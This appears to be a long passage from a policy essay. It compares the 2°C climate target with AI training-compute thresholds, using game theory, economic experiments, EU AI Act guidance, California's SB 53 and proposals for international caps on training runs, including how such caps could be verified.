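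The Council of the European Union adopted the 2°C target in 1996. Hans Joachim Schellnhuber, whose reasoning the German advisers had followed, also won over Angela Merkel, who was Germany's environment minister when the advisers reported and later became chancellor. Jaeger and Jaeger think this set off the political process that led the G8 countries and then the Copenhagen Accord to endorse the number in 2009. The accord recognised "the scientific view" that warming should stay below 2°C. It was not legally binding, and the countries at the conference agreed only to take note of it.

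Scientists generally regarded the 2°C target as a political decision, although politicians treated it as a scientific result. Jaeger and Jaeger observe that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses the research for governments, had never discussed the target in its reports.

### Three ways to understand the number

Jaeger and Jaeger distinguish three views of the 2°C target. On the catastrophe view, it is the point beyond which warming becomes disastrous. On the cost-benefit view, it is the level at which further cuts in emissions would cost more than the damage they prevent. On the focal point view, it is a number that stands out enough for governments, companies and cities to organise their efforts around it.

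They think the catastrophe and cost-benefit views are both informative, but that neither explains why the number should be 2. The arguments they review support quite different limits.

| Argument | Limit it suggests |
|---|---|
| Nordhaus's later comparison of costs and benefits | About 3.5°C |
| Preventing the breakdown of a system of Atlantic currents | About 2.5°C |
| Costs and benefits, using curves that fit the economist Nicholas Stern's figures | About 2°C |
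| An estimate of how many people would face water shortages | 1.5°C |
| Figures for costs and damage that the EU quoted in 2005 | 1°C or even 0.5°C |

Only the argument based on Stern's figures leads to 2°C. Stern gave too few figures to identify a best limit, so Jaeger and Jaeger had to draw the curves themselves. The breakdown of the Atlantic currents would be less disastrous than it sounds. A study that Jaeger and Jaeger cite expected fishing to suffer most, and fishing made up about 2% of Norway's national product.

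They therefore prefer the focal point view. They compare a 50 km/h speed limit with limits of 47, 10 and 100, and add that a city can adjust its limit later if experience shows a need, without first working out the highest and lowest limits it could accept. They think 2°C is good enough in the same way. It is a simpler number than 1.5, and most people understand temperature better than parts per million of a gas. They admit that 3°C or 2°F might have worked too, but by 2009 no other target was nearly as prominent.

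This seems right as an explanation of why people settled on 2 and not 1.9, but it is much less convincing about how the number could change what countries do. A speed limit sets how fast each driver may go, but a limit on global temperature doesn't set how much each country may emit, as Jaeger and Jaeger partly acknowledge. Two governments can both endorse 2°C while each believes that the other should make most of the cuts. They would then agree on the total but not on how to divide it, which is the more difficult question.

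Jaeger and Jaeger expect the world to exceed 2°C for a time, and say this is no more an objection to the target than speeding is to a speed limit. But police can fine a driver who speeds, whereas nobody in particular has broken a rule if the average temperature passes 2°C.

A focal point also helps only if countries want to cut emissions when others do. The Jaegers accept that no major economy will make serious cuts if it fears economic disruption, even if its competitors take the same risk. They reply that an economy can settle into more than one stable state, and that some countries could cut emissions and prosper whatever their competitors did. If so, those countries don't need anyone else to share the target, although the target may help them direct investment towards a common aim. If the Jaegers are wrong, countries face a prisoner's dilemma in which each does best by letting others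 make the cuts, and making the number more prominent won't change that.

### What critics say about the target

*Targets in International Climate Policy* (Otto and Held, 2022) describes two main criticisms of the 2°C goal. The economist Richard Tol thinks it is the wrong goal because it leads to inefficient policies. Oliver Geden, who has advised governments at climate negotiations, thinks it has failed to produce the necessary cuts and would replace it with a target of zero emissions.

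Zero has some of the advantages that Schelling saw in "no gas". Each country can aim for it separately, and other countries can check its progress without first agreeing on its fair share of a global total. Countries could still disagree about how soon each has to reach it.

Otto and Held defend 2°C as a precaution. Governments didn't know enough about the damage from warming to find the best limit, so they used the range of past temperatures to pick a cautious one. Otto and Held think the two sides misunderstand each other, with critics judging the target as a tool for changing behaviour and defenders judging it as a decision made under uncertainty. This is a fair reply to Tol, whose objection assumes that someone can calculate the efficient level of warming. It doesn't help much against Geden, because governments can ignore even a well-chosen limit.

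The Paris Agreement of 2015 put the 2°C target into a treaty for the first time. Its parties agreed to hold warming "well below" 2°C and, after pressure from small island states, to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. They also agreed to aim for a balance between greenhouse gas emissions and removals in the second half of the century. These goals still stand in 2026, with 2°C as the outer limit, but the stricter target beside it makes it less useful as a focal point. Countries' pledges before Paris would have limited warming only to about 2.7°C, according to Hurlstone, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperation studies of catastrophe avoidance*.

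### An experiment with a known and an unknown threshold

If warming became catastrophic at exactly 2°C, countries might find it easier to cooperate. The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested this idea in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), with 400 participants in groups of ten.

Each player had €11 to spend on chips and another €20, about €15 of which every player would lose if the group bought too few. A player could buy up to ten cheap chips at €0.10 each and up to ten expensive ones at €1 each. The two kinds of chip stood for easy and costly ways of cutting emissions. Before buying any, the players proposed a target for the group and pledged how much they would contribute, but the pledges weren't binding.

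Half of the groups knew that they needed 150 chips to avoid catastrophe. The others knew only that the threshold was between 100 and 200, with every number equally likely. Groups that knew the threshold avoided catastrophe in 18 of 20 games. For groups that didn't, catastrophe was certain in 16 of 20 games and at least 80% likely in the other four. So the average contribution per group was at least 135 chips with a known threshold and at most 104 with an unknown one. Some groups were also unsure how large the loss would be, but Hurlstone and colleagues report that this didn't reduce cooperation.

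The payoffs explain the difference. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) describes a later experiment with the same basic rules, except that every chip bought also paid each player €0.05. Suppose a group needs 150 chips, and every player buys ten cheap chips and five expensive ones. Each spends €6, receives €7.50 and ends up with €32.50. A player who bought nothing would reduce the total to 135, lose €15 and end up with €22.75. Everyone therefore has good reason to contribute as long as the others do. Buying nothing is also stable, since no player can reach 150 alone, but it leaves each player with only €16, so this is a coordination game in which everyone prefers the same outcome.

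A threshold somewhere between 100 and 200 puts the players in a prisoner's dilemma. The group would do best to buy all 200 chips, which would leave each player with €30. But a player who skipped her ten expensive chips would save €10 and give up only €0.50 in payments. The chance of catastrophe would rise by ten percentage points, which costs her €1.50 on average, so she would expect to end up with €38. If all the players reason this way, the group buys only 100 chips and catastrophe is practically certain. At that point even the cheap chips aren't worth buying, because each costs €0.10 and returns €0.05 to its buyer.

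### How precise the threshold has to be

In a follow-up experiment reported in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg predicted that groups would succeed when uncertainty was below a certain level and fail when it was above. We can calculate that level from the payoffs. If the possible thresholds cover a range of W chips, one more chip within that range reduces the chance of losing €15 by 1/W. The chip is worth 15/W + 0.05 euros to the player who buys it. An expensive chip costs €1, so it is worth buying only if W is less than about 16.

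| Possible thresholds | What one more €1 chip is worth to its buyer | Groups that avoided catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15.05 if it completes the total, otherwise €0.05 | 80% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 40% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | None |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | None |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | None |

The results fit the prediction well. Even the groups in the 145 to 155 condition did better than one would expect from the 40% figure. Their average chance of avoiding catastrophe was 75%, compared with 85% for groups that knew the threshold (Hurlstone and colleagues, 2025).

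Countries make repeated decisions about emissions, though, and may learn more about the danger over time. Hurlstone, White and Newell therefore had 240 people in Australia play a ten-round game in groups of six. Each player started with $40 and could contribute up to $4 a round. If the group's total was below the threshold, everyone lost 90% of what they had left. Some groups knew the threshold was $120, while others knew only that it was between $0 and $240. Halfway through the game, some of the uncertain groups received a warning that narrowed the range.

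| What the groups knew | Average contribution | Average chance of avoiding catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly $120 | $119 | 90% |
| $0 to $240 | $101 | 42% |
| $0 to $240, later $84 to $156 | $109 | 38% |
| $0 to $240, later $108 to $132 | $124 | 61% |

Uncertainty reduced the chance of success less than in the one-round games, but still more than halved it. An earlier experiment by Dannenberg and others, with the same rules for the known and unknown thresholds, found almost the same gap, with a 100% chance of success when the threshold was known and about 42% when it was unknown. The narrower warning led people to contribute more. Their chance of success rose from 42% to 61%, but this could have been due to luck, since there were only ten groups in each condition. The groups given the narrower warning could have made themselves completely safe for about $2 more per player, but only two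 of the ten did.

A known threshold isn't enough to secure cooperation if the danger beyond it is small. In a 2008 experiment by Manfred Milinski and others, which the 2016 review describes, groups of six knew that they had to contribute €120 in total. If they failed, they lost their remaining money with a probability of 10%, 50% or 90%. None of the groups succeeded at 10%, one in ten did at 50%, and half did at 90%. These results roughly match the incentives. A player who gave a fair share kept €20 of her €40. If nobody gave anything, she would keep an average of €36 at 10%, €20 at 50% and €4 at 90%.

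### What the experiments show about agreed numbers

In all these experiments, the threshold was a real danger point, because the experimenters took money from everyone in a group that fell short, whatever its members had agreed. Nobody knows of a similar point at exactly 2°C, and a government that exceeds an agreed number suffers no automatic loss. The success of the groups that knew their threshold therefore doesn't show that countries would respect an arbitrary number just because they all knew it.

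The targets that groups set for themselves provide more direct evidence. In the 2025 experiment, the average of the players' proposals became the group's official target. When the threshold was known, players pledged about as much as the target required and then contributed about as much as they had pledged. When it was unknown and they received no narrow warning, they pledged less than the target required and contributed less than they had pledged. Everyone knew the agreed target in both cases, but players kept to it only when they had good reason to fear missing the threshold.

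Promises can still be useful when the threshold is known, as it was in an experiment by Alessandro Tavoni and others. Among groups that started with unequal wealth, only 20% succeeded when players couldn't announce their intentions, but 60% did when they could. The announcements let richer players show that they would pay more, and the poorer players believed them. This helped players work out how to share the cost, which a common number doesn't settle.

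*Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* explains that a known danger can create a coordination game for large emitters, such as China and the United States, if the world can't avoid the danger without them. A small country may be confident that its own emissions won't determine whether the world avoids the danger, and then it has little reason to cut them, even if everyone knows exactly where the danger begins.

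### Giving an agreed number consequences

If crossing an agreed number isn't dangerous in itself, the parties have to attach a consequence to crossing it. Barrett and Dannenberg suggest doing this through trade restrictions and technical standards.

The Montreal Protocol, a treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, restricts trade in those chemicals between countries that have joined and countries that haven't. Hurlstone and colleagues credit the threat of these restrictions with turning a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game. A simplified example shows how that can happen. Suppose meeting a treaty's limits costs a country 10 and brings it a benefit of 2, whatever other countries do. It would lose 8 by joining, so it stays out.

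Now suppose members refuse to trade with non-members, and that losing all its trade would cost a country 20. If a share q of its trading partners have joined, staying out costs the country 20q in lost trade. Joining costs it the original 8, plus 20(1 − q) because it can no longer trade with the others. Each country therefore prefers to join only if more than 70% of its partners have joined. Both a world with no members and one with every country as a member are now stable, and a treaty can help countries reach the second by taking effect only once enough of them have signed.

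The restriction works only if members would stop trading with a country that breaks the rules. That may be expensive when the country is large, and each member would rather let the others do it. Weingast's citizens face the same difficulty, and a clear number helps in the same way, because every member knows when to act and can expect the others to act too. For this purpose, the number has to apply to something an individual country does. Members could use a national limit on the production of a chemical, but not 2°C, since no single country causes the world to exceed it.

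Disapproval is a much weaker consequence. Barrett and Dannenberg later let players rate one another's pledges or contributions when the threshold was uncertain, much as governments review one another under the Paris Agreement. According to the 2016 review, this raised contributions only slightly. In an experiment by Milinski and others, players could give or refuse one another money after seeing who had contributed to climate protection. They contributed considerably more in rounds when the others could see their contributions.

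Technical standards can make compliance attractive without punishment. If most countries require cars to have a certain kind of charging socket, a manufacturer that wants to sell abroad has a good reason to use it, and a country that adopts the same socket gets a wider choice of cars. These reasons become stronger as more countries adopt it. The comparison with driving sides fits here because each party wants to match the others. Hurlstone and colleagues describe proposals for a small group of countries to share benefits such as common technology standards only with countries that cut their emissions.

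But the benefit of matching has to come from, or depend on, the action the treaty is supposed to encourage. A common socket makes electric cars more useful, but a factory doesn't work any better when foreign factories have the same emissions limit. The countries that agreed on the limit would have to create a reason to respect it themselves, for example by refusing to buy goods from factories that exceed it.

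## Who would be coordinating with whom on a compute threshold

A compute threshold can work more like a common charging socket or more like a common emissions limit, depending on who is using it and what they want from it. Developers and regulators need it to classify models, and legislatures may want to copy it from one another. But competing developers may want to escape the duties it triggers, and governments could one day turn it into a cap on the size of any training run.

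For each of these relations, we ask whether each party would want to comply because the others do. The payoffs in the tables are illustrative. Each cell shows the row party's payoff first and the column party's second.

### Counting the operations

Developers can't compare a model's training compute with the 10^25 FLOP threshold until they know which operations to count. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) include a rough formula for large language models. A developer multiplies the number of parameters (mostly the model's weights) by the number of tokens (short pieces of text) it trains on, and by 6. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens comes to 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

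The formula counts a multiplication and the addition that follows it as two operations. If everyone counted the pair as one, the 6 would become a 3 and the same model's training compute would be 9 × 10^24. Legislators could then halve the threshold, and the law would cover the same models as before.

| | Regulator reads the pair as two | Regulator reads the pair as one |
|---|---|---|
| Developer counts the pair as two | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
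| Developer counts the pair as one | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The table assumes that the developer wants the regulator to understand its report. If the two count compute differently, the regulator may put the model on the wrong side of the threshold. Choosing a counting method is then like the driving-side game, because neither method is better and each party should use whichever one the other uses, with or without a fine.

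Most counting rules are different, because changing them also changes which models the law covers. Under the Commission's general rule, developers should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. California's SB 53 is much briefer, and the text that AGORA reproduces does not mention several kinds of compute.

| What the developer spends compute on | Commission's guidelines | SB 53 |
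|---|---|---|
| The original training run | Counts | Counts |
| Its own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training that rewards good outputs) | Counts | Counts |
| Generating synthetic data that it keeps private | Counts, including data it discards | Not mentioned |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | Need not count | Not mentioned |
| Training a larger model for a smaller one to imitate | Need not count | Not mentioned |
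| Safety tests and failed experiments | Need not count | Not mentioned |

Suppose a developer uses 7 × 10^25 FLOP for the original run, 1 × 10^25 for fine-tuning and 3 × 10^25 to generate private synthetic data, most of which it throws away. By the Commission's method, the total is 1.1 × 10^26. If California leaves out the synthetic data, its total is 8 × 10^25, which is below the state's threshold of 10^26. The difference doesn't matter in Europe today, since both totals are well above the EU's threshold of 10^25. But if the EU raised its threshold to 10^26 to match California, the developer would still have duties for this model in Europe but not in California.

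Developers also have a stake in which method regulators choose. Companies often use distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one. Suppose the larger model took 5 × 10^25 FLOP and the smaller one took 6 × 10^24, including the compute for generating its training data. Under the guidelines, the smaller model stays below 10^25 because its developer doesn't have to count the compute used to train the larger one. A developer that sells distilled models will like this rule. A regulator who worries that dangerous abilities pass from the larger model to the smaller one has good reason to reject it, though the Commission can still designate such a model on other evidence.

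The parties therefore have a common interest in settling on some method of counting compute, but they may disagree about which, so most of the counting rules pose a mixed-motive coordination problem. For developers whose models are far from the threshold, who mainly want to know what to report, agreeing on the rules is most like agreeing on which side of the road to drive on. A developer whose model is close to the threshold would sometimes prefer to count differently from everyone else if nobody noticed.

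Even with a shared method, developers can report different figures for the same amount of compute. They may estimate their compute in any way they judge accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. Two developers whose models each took exactly 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP could therefore report 8.5 × 10^24 and 1.5 × 10^25, and only the second would be above the threshold. This margin is wider than the gap between 10^25 and 1.2 × 10^25, so counting compute more exactly would do more to treat developers alike than choosing more carefully between those two numbers.

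Companies sometimes need to match one another's method of counting compute as well as the regulator's. According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, the GPAI guidelines treat a company that modifies another's model as a provider in its own right if the modification takes more than a third of the original compute. Suppose the original took 3 × 10^25 FLOP and the modification took 8 × 10^24, or 27%. If the original developer had counted each multiply-add pair as one operation instead of two, it would have reported 1.5 × 10^25. The second company would then have calculated 53% and wrongly concluded that it had become a provider.

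SB 53 adds the compute used for modifications to that of the original training run, rather than applying a one-third rule. However, its definition of a frontier developer seems to cover only someone who personally used, or intends to use, enough compute to cross the threshold. A company that operates in both places has to apply two tests to the same modification, even if the two laws come to share the same threshold number.

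Coordination is a strong reason to have a common method of counting compute, but that method would be just as useful with a threshold of 3 × 10^25. The Commission has partly provided such a method in its guidelines. These are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but developers can learn from them how the Commission intends to count.

### Legislatures choosing between 10^25 and 10^26

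Suppose the EU prefers a threshold of 10^25 and California prefers 10^26. Each gets a payoff of 4 from using its preferred number and 1 from using the other. If they use the same number, each gets 1 more, because developers find the rules slightly easier to follow.

| | California uses 10^25 | California uses 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| EU uses 10^25 | 5, 2 | 4, 4 |
| EU uses 10^26 | 1, 1 | 2, 5 |

Each legislature does best with its preferred number whatever the other does, so they choose different thresholds. If matching were worth 5 instead of 1, both would rather share either number than differ, and they would face the same difficulty as the two diners with different favourite restaurants. A legislature benefits from switching to the other's number only if matching is worth more than the 3 it gives up by adopting a number it likes less.

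The gain from matching on the number alone seems small. A developer has to work out its model's compute only once, and comparing the result with two numbers takes no more effort than comparing it with one. A model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP is above both thresholds, so its developer has to follow both sets of duties. The developer would still have to follow both if either threshold were changed to match the other.

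A model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 but below California's threshold of 10^26. If California moved to 10^25, the developer would have more duties than before. If the EU moved to 10^26, the developer would have fewer, but only because the EU would no longer regulate the model as a systemic risk. The developer's duties would fall by the same amount if the EU moved to 4 × 10^25, which would not match any other jurisdiction's threshold.

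Developers would save more if the duties themselves matched, so that one safety report or one audit satisfied several governments. SB 53 already allows something like this for incident reports. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal reporting rule that is at least roughly as strict as the state's, and developers who follow the federal rule then count as complying with the state's. This arrangement doesn't require the two governments to use the same compute threshold.

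Legislatures also have reasons to prefer different numbers. The EU wanted its threshold to cover the strongest existing models. In its findings for SB 53, the California legislature said it wanted to alert the public to serious risks from the most advanced systems while "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". A government that puts more weight on that burden, or imposes more expensive duties, will reasonably choose a higher threshold, even if it agrees with everyone else about the dangers.

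Still, several American instruments have used 10^26. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, wrote that it had "emerged as a standard for additional scrutiny". At the time, this fairly described the executive order and SB 1047, but not the EU AI Act, which he also cited as an example of the approach. The two state laws that followed made it more accurate within the United States.

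It is less clear why lawmakers keep choosing 10^26. They may want to match other governments, which would be a sign of coordination value. They may instead want to avoid studying the question themselves, or to use a number their opponents have already accepted. We could tell these motives apart if California moved to 3 × 10^26. A legislature that wanted to match would have a reason to follow, while one that had only relied on others' research might keep 10^26.

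New York's amendment is the best evidence that matching matters, but the state was already using 10^26 before it adopted California's definition. It kept that number and changed everything around it to match California.

A federal bill shows similar copying. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft that would cover large developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). It also defined catastrophic harm as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. Both tests are already in SB 53. The dollar and casualty figures are therefore part of a shared American template too, although there is no need for everyone to use the same number of deaths to define a catastrophe.

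Congress could also make coordination among the states unnecessary by replacing their rules. The draft would block state laws on how developers build models, and the block would end after three years unless Congress renewed it. The draft's safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act, which was introduced in July and was still waiting for a committee hearing in September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Trahan's office said that the bill would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. If the bill passed, Congress would have imposed a single American rule on developers.

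The EU and US thresholds may also move closer together. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues that the EU raise its threshold to 10^26 and review it periodically. Reviewing the threshold was among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). If the EU adopts 10^26, that alone won't show that it wanted to match California, because it may only want to stop covering models that are no longer among the most advanced.

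### Developers who compete with each other

Suppose two rival developers can each test their models for dangerous abilities. Testing costs a developer 3. A test by either one is worth 2 to each developer, because an accident with either one's model would damage public trust in the whole industry.

| | Developer B tests | Developer B doesn't test |
|---|---|---|
| Developer A tests | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
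| Developer A doesn't test | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

Each developer's payoff is 1 higher if it doesn't test, whatever the other does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose an industry association announces that responsible developers test every model above 10^25 FLOP. Both developers now know when they are supposed to test, but the payoffs haven't changed. Even if developer B becomes certain that developer A will test, B still saves 3 and loses only 2 by skipping its own tests.

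A voluntary threshold might do better if the companies expect to deal with each other for a long time. Suppose two companies test every year, but both stop for good if either cheats. A company that cheats gets 2 this year and nothing afterwards, instead of 1 every year. Testing is the better choice if each year matters to it at least half as much as the year before. An agreed threshold helps, as it did for Weingast's citizens, because it makes clear when a company has broken its word. But the companies must be able to see whether their rivals ran the tests, and the arrangement becomes fragile if one of them believes that being ahead this year will decide the race.

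California's lawmakers found that the major developers already routinely published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all developers reported consistently or in enough detail to protect the public. This fits the prisoner's dilemma only roughly, since several companies did publish something without a law requiring it. Publishing a framework may benefit a company, for example by earning customers' trust, and it is much less of a burden than delaying a model because of test results.

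A law changes the payoffs if it penalizes developers for not testing. In the table, any expected penalty above 1 makes testing the better choice whatever the rival does. With a penalty of 2, for example, a developer that skips its tests gets 0 if its rival tests and −2 if its rival doesn't, compared with 1 and −1 for testing. The law solves the problem without turning it into a coordination problem, because each developer has reason to test even if it expects everyone else to cheat.

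Both companies can still welcome such a law, since each gets 1 when it binds them both and 0 when neither tests. A company can support a legal duty and refuse to take it on alone without being hypocritical, because it may need to know that its rivals will bear the same cost. That assurance is probably the strongest reason for a developer to want a common rule. The benefit comes from enforcing the duty on every competitor, so it would be just as large with a threshold of 1.2 × 10^25.

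The law also has to cover the relevant competitors. A rule that applied only to companies based in Europe would leave them facing foreign rivals with lower costs. The AI Act avoids this by applying to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based.

The expected penalty for concealing a model's compute depends on the chance of being caught. In the earlier invented example, the duties cost €5 million per model. If a company caught concealing compute had to pay a €15 million fine and then carry out the duties anyway, concealment would save money on average when the chance of being caught was below one in four. Ansari points out that the EU, the US executive order and the British approach have all relied on compute figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical check. Most large companies have other reasons not to lie to a regulator,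 but if outsiders can't verify the figures, companies can be less sure that their rivals are complying too.

### Governments agreeing to a cap

All the thresholds now in law allow developers to train larger models if they accept extra duties. Some writers have proposed international agreements that would forbid training runs above a certain size. Suppose two governments agree to such a cap. If both respect it, each gets a payoff of 3. If both exceed it, each gets 1, because they share the dangers of a race. If only one exceeds it, that government gets g and the other gets 0.

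| | State B respects the cap | State B exceeds the cap |
|---|---|---|
| State A respects the cap | 3, 3 | 0, g |
| State A exceeds the cap | g, 0 | 1, 1 |

If g is 5, each government gains by exceeding the cap whatever the other does, so they are in a prisoner's dilemma. If g is 2, each prefers to respect the cap as long as the other does, so they are in an assurance game. In that case, a government should comply if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do so.

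The nature of the problem therefore depends on what governments believe they would gain by racing alone. The MIRI Technical Governance Team's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argues that dangerous development anywhere threatens everyone, including the country that does it. A government that agreed would put g well below 3. A government that expected its own advanced AI to be safe and to bring it a lasting military advantage would put g much higher. These two governments could favor the same cap and still be playing different games, and no choice of number would settle their disagreement about the danger.

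#### What verification and sanctions change

In the assurance game, verification may be all the governments need. Each wants to comply if the other does, so inspections that show compliance remove the main reason to break the agreement. The MIRI team likewise describes verification as a source of assurance for participants who don't trust each other blindly.

In the prisoner's dilemma, verification helps only if detected violations have consequences. Suppose g is 5 and the other government responds to a violation by abandoning the cap too, soon enough that the violator gets 1 instead of 5. Violating is then worth less than 3 if the chance of detection is above 50%. If other countries also impose sanctions that cost the violator 4, a chance above 25% is enough.

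Even then, complying isn't always a government's best choice. If it expects its rival to exceed the cap and escape punishment, it still does better by exceeding the cap too, which gives it 1 rather than 0. Detection and sanctions turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, much as the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol did, but the governments still need confidence in each other.

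The MIRI team suggests economic penalties and visa bans for countries that don't join, and access to permitted AI infrastructure for those that do. Belfield proposes that an international agency certify each country's regulation of advanced AI, and that only certified countries be allowed to import the most advanced chips. This could be a strong incentive because, as Belfield notes, many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies. By comparison, each type of equipment on the international control list for nuclear exports has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. But the countries where the chip supply companies operate would have less to fear from losing access, and they include some that a cap would most need to restrain.

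The technology for verifying a treaty is not ready. Ansari examined 20 technical mechanisms and found that the ones treaties would need most, such as counters built into chips and cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, are the least mature. He cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. Cloud companies' billing records are already usable, but they don't cover a government's own machines. He thinks inspectors would only need to be able to detect tampering, as in nuclear inspections, which is more realistic than making tampering impossible.

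#### The caps on offer

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight sets of proposals for enforcing international agreements on AI. Four have no numerical cap. The other four, which are MIRI's agreement and proposals by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and by Anthony Aguirre, have caps that differ by a factor of a thousand.

| Proposal | Monitoring or licensing begins | Training forbidden above |
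|---|---|---|
| MIRI Technical Governance Team | 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | No lower line | 10^25 FLOP |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
| Aguirre | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |

A model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP would be illegal under the caps of MIRI and Al Ramiah and would need a licence under the other two proposals. The proposals also differ in their other limits. MIRI's separately caps further training of existing models at 10^23 FLOP, while Miotti limits the speed of computing facilities to 10^19 operations per second and Aguirre limits it to 10^20.

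The MIRI team's reasons for so low a cap concern how much a given amount of compute may achieve in future. But the caps also differ in how easily other countries could detect a violation today. The Commission's guidelines estimate compute by multiplying the number of chips by their running time, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve in practice. One of their examples uses Nvidia's H100 chip, which has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second, and assumes it achieves 50% of that. On the same assumptions, a secret training run would reach each cap after the following times.

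| Cap | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 23 days | 56 hours | 6 hours |
| 10^25 FLOP | 234 days | 23 days | 56 hours |
| 10^27 FLOP | 64 years | 6 years | 234 days |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can still find most facilities with about 10,000 H100s, which draw about 10 megawatts and need large cooling plants. At 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. A violator could therefore exceed a cap of 10^24 FLOP in just over three weeks in an unremarkable building, but would need a much larger facility to exceed 10^27 FLOP within a few years.

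Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of 10,000 chips is based on a single analysis of public images. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites, but a government that tried to hide a facility would be harder to catch. Koopmanschap and Barten think that concealed sites of between 10,000 and 100,000 chips can't be ruled out. About 4.5 million of the 20.2 million AI chips in their figures haven't been traced to an identified company, and they estimate that around a million would remain unaccounted for after further investigation. They also don't say how countries should respond to a violation, although detection is useful in a prisoner's dilemma only because countries can respond to what they find.

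Because of these differences, not just any shared cap would do. A cap of 10^27 is easier to verify than one of 10^24, but it allows much more powerful models. Governments would need to weigh the difficulty of catching a violation against the danger of what the cap permits. Only after that could they choose among the remaining numbers on the basis of what they could agree on.

#### Whether any cap is a focal point

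If negotiators had to name the same cap without talking, it isn't obvious which they would choose. All the proposals use powers of ten, which narrows the possibilities but leaves open which power they would pick. Two of the proposals forbid training above 10^27, which arguably makes it the most popular cap, but two is a small number and both proposals come from advocates rather than governments.

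The number 10^25 appears most often. It is the cap in one proposal, the point at which two others begin to require a licence, and the threshold in the AI Act. But in three of these four cases the developer may go above it. A negotiator who proposed 10^25 because everyone had heard of it would have to explain why the threshold at which Europe begins asking for safety tests should also be a worldwide cap. A negotiator who looked to American law would instead find 10^26, which none of the four proposals uses as a cap.

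A rule against training anything larger than the largest existing model might stand out more than any of these numbers. Like Schelling's "no gas", it would mark a difference that people could describe without a number. But it would favour the country that had already trained the largest model, and other countries might not believe its claims about the model's size. The rule also wouldn't satisfy people who think existing models are already too dangerous.

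None of the caps is prominent enough yet to be a focal point. That may change, since a number becomes easier to agree on once a few governments have used it, as 2°C did after the EU adopted it. But a prominent cap would not change governments' payoffs in the table, and in the experiments on catastrophe, agreeing on a target did little by itself.

### Helping people watch the same models

The best case for a wider coordination value is that a common threshold gives regulators, auditors, journalists and researchers the same short list of models to focus on, when there are far more than they can examine. This doesn't depend on developers or governments wanting to match each other's behaviour. A regulator who finds a flaw in a model can compare notes with others who have studied it, an auditor can develop one set of tests that several governments accept, and the public can ask why a company has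 published nothing about a model that everyone agrees is on the list.

Outsiders already use legal thresholds in this way. The Commission's guidelines treat 10^23 FLOP as a sign that a model is general-purpose, which brings it under the AI Act's lighter duties. When the Commission published them, the research organisation Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above that line and another 126 that might be, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. Anyone could use such a count to ask whether the models' developers were complying. The 126 uncertain cases also show how much the count depends on what developers disclose. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to consider this dependence when it reviews the law's definitions each year, with the aim of letting people other than the developer verify who is covered.

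This is real coordination value, because an auditor learns more when she works on the models that other people are studying, and she would switch to a different list if they did. She doesn't need the threat of a penalty to use the shared list. If the EU and the American states all adopted 3 × 10^25, she would have the same reason to follow that number instead.

However, watching the same models is not always better. Suppose three regulators can each examine ten models. If they all choose the same ten, they can check one another's findings, but they could cover thirty by dividing the work. A common threshold is compatible with either plan, since it determines which models they consider but not how they divide them. Examining a model twice is most useful for the few that could do the most harm, because a mistake by one regulator would matter most there.

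The threshold also has to produce a list of a useful length. A common threshold of 10^23 would have covered more than 200 models in 2025, too many for everyone to follow closely. A threshold of 10^25 covered around 20 at the end of 2024, and one of 10^28 would have covered none. So the wish for a shared list can settle the choice between 10^25 and 1.2 × 10^25, but it can't justify a threshold that picks out too many models or the wrong ones.

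Regulators could get much of the same benefit by publishing the names of the models they cover. A list would settle doubtful cases and could include a small but dangerous model that a compute threshold would miss. A numerical threshold, however, applies before anyone has drawn up a list. Under the AI Act, a developer that can foresee crossing 10^25 FLOP must notify the Commission within two weeks, which may be before training begins. If several governments used the same number and counting method, they could all learn of the model at about the same time and prepare to examine it together.

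## How the meaning of a fixed compute number changes over time

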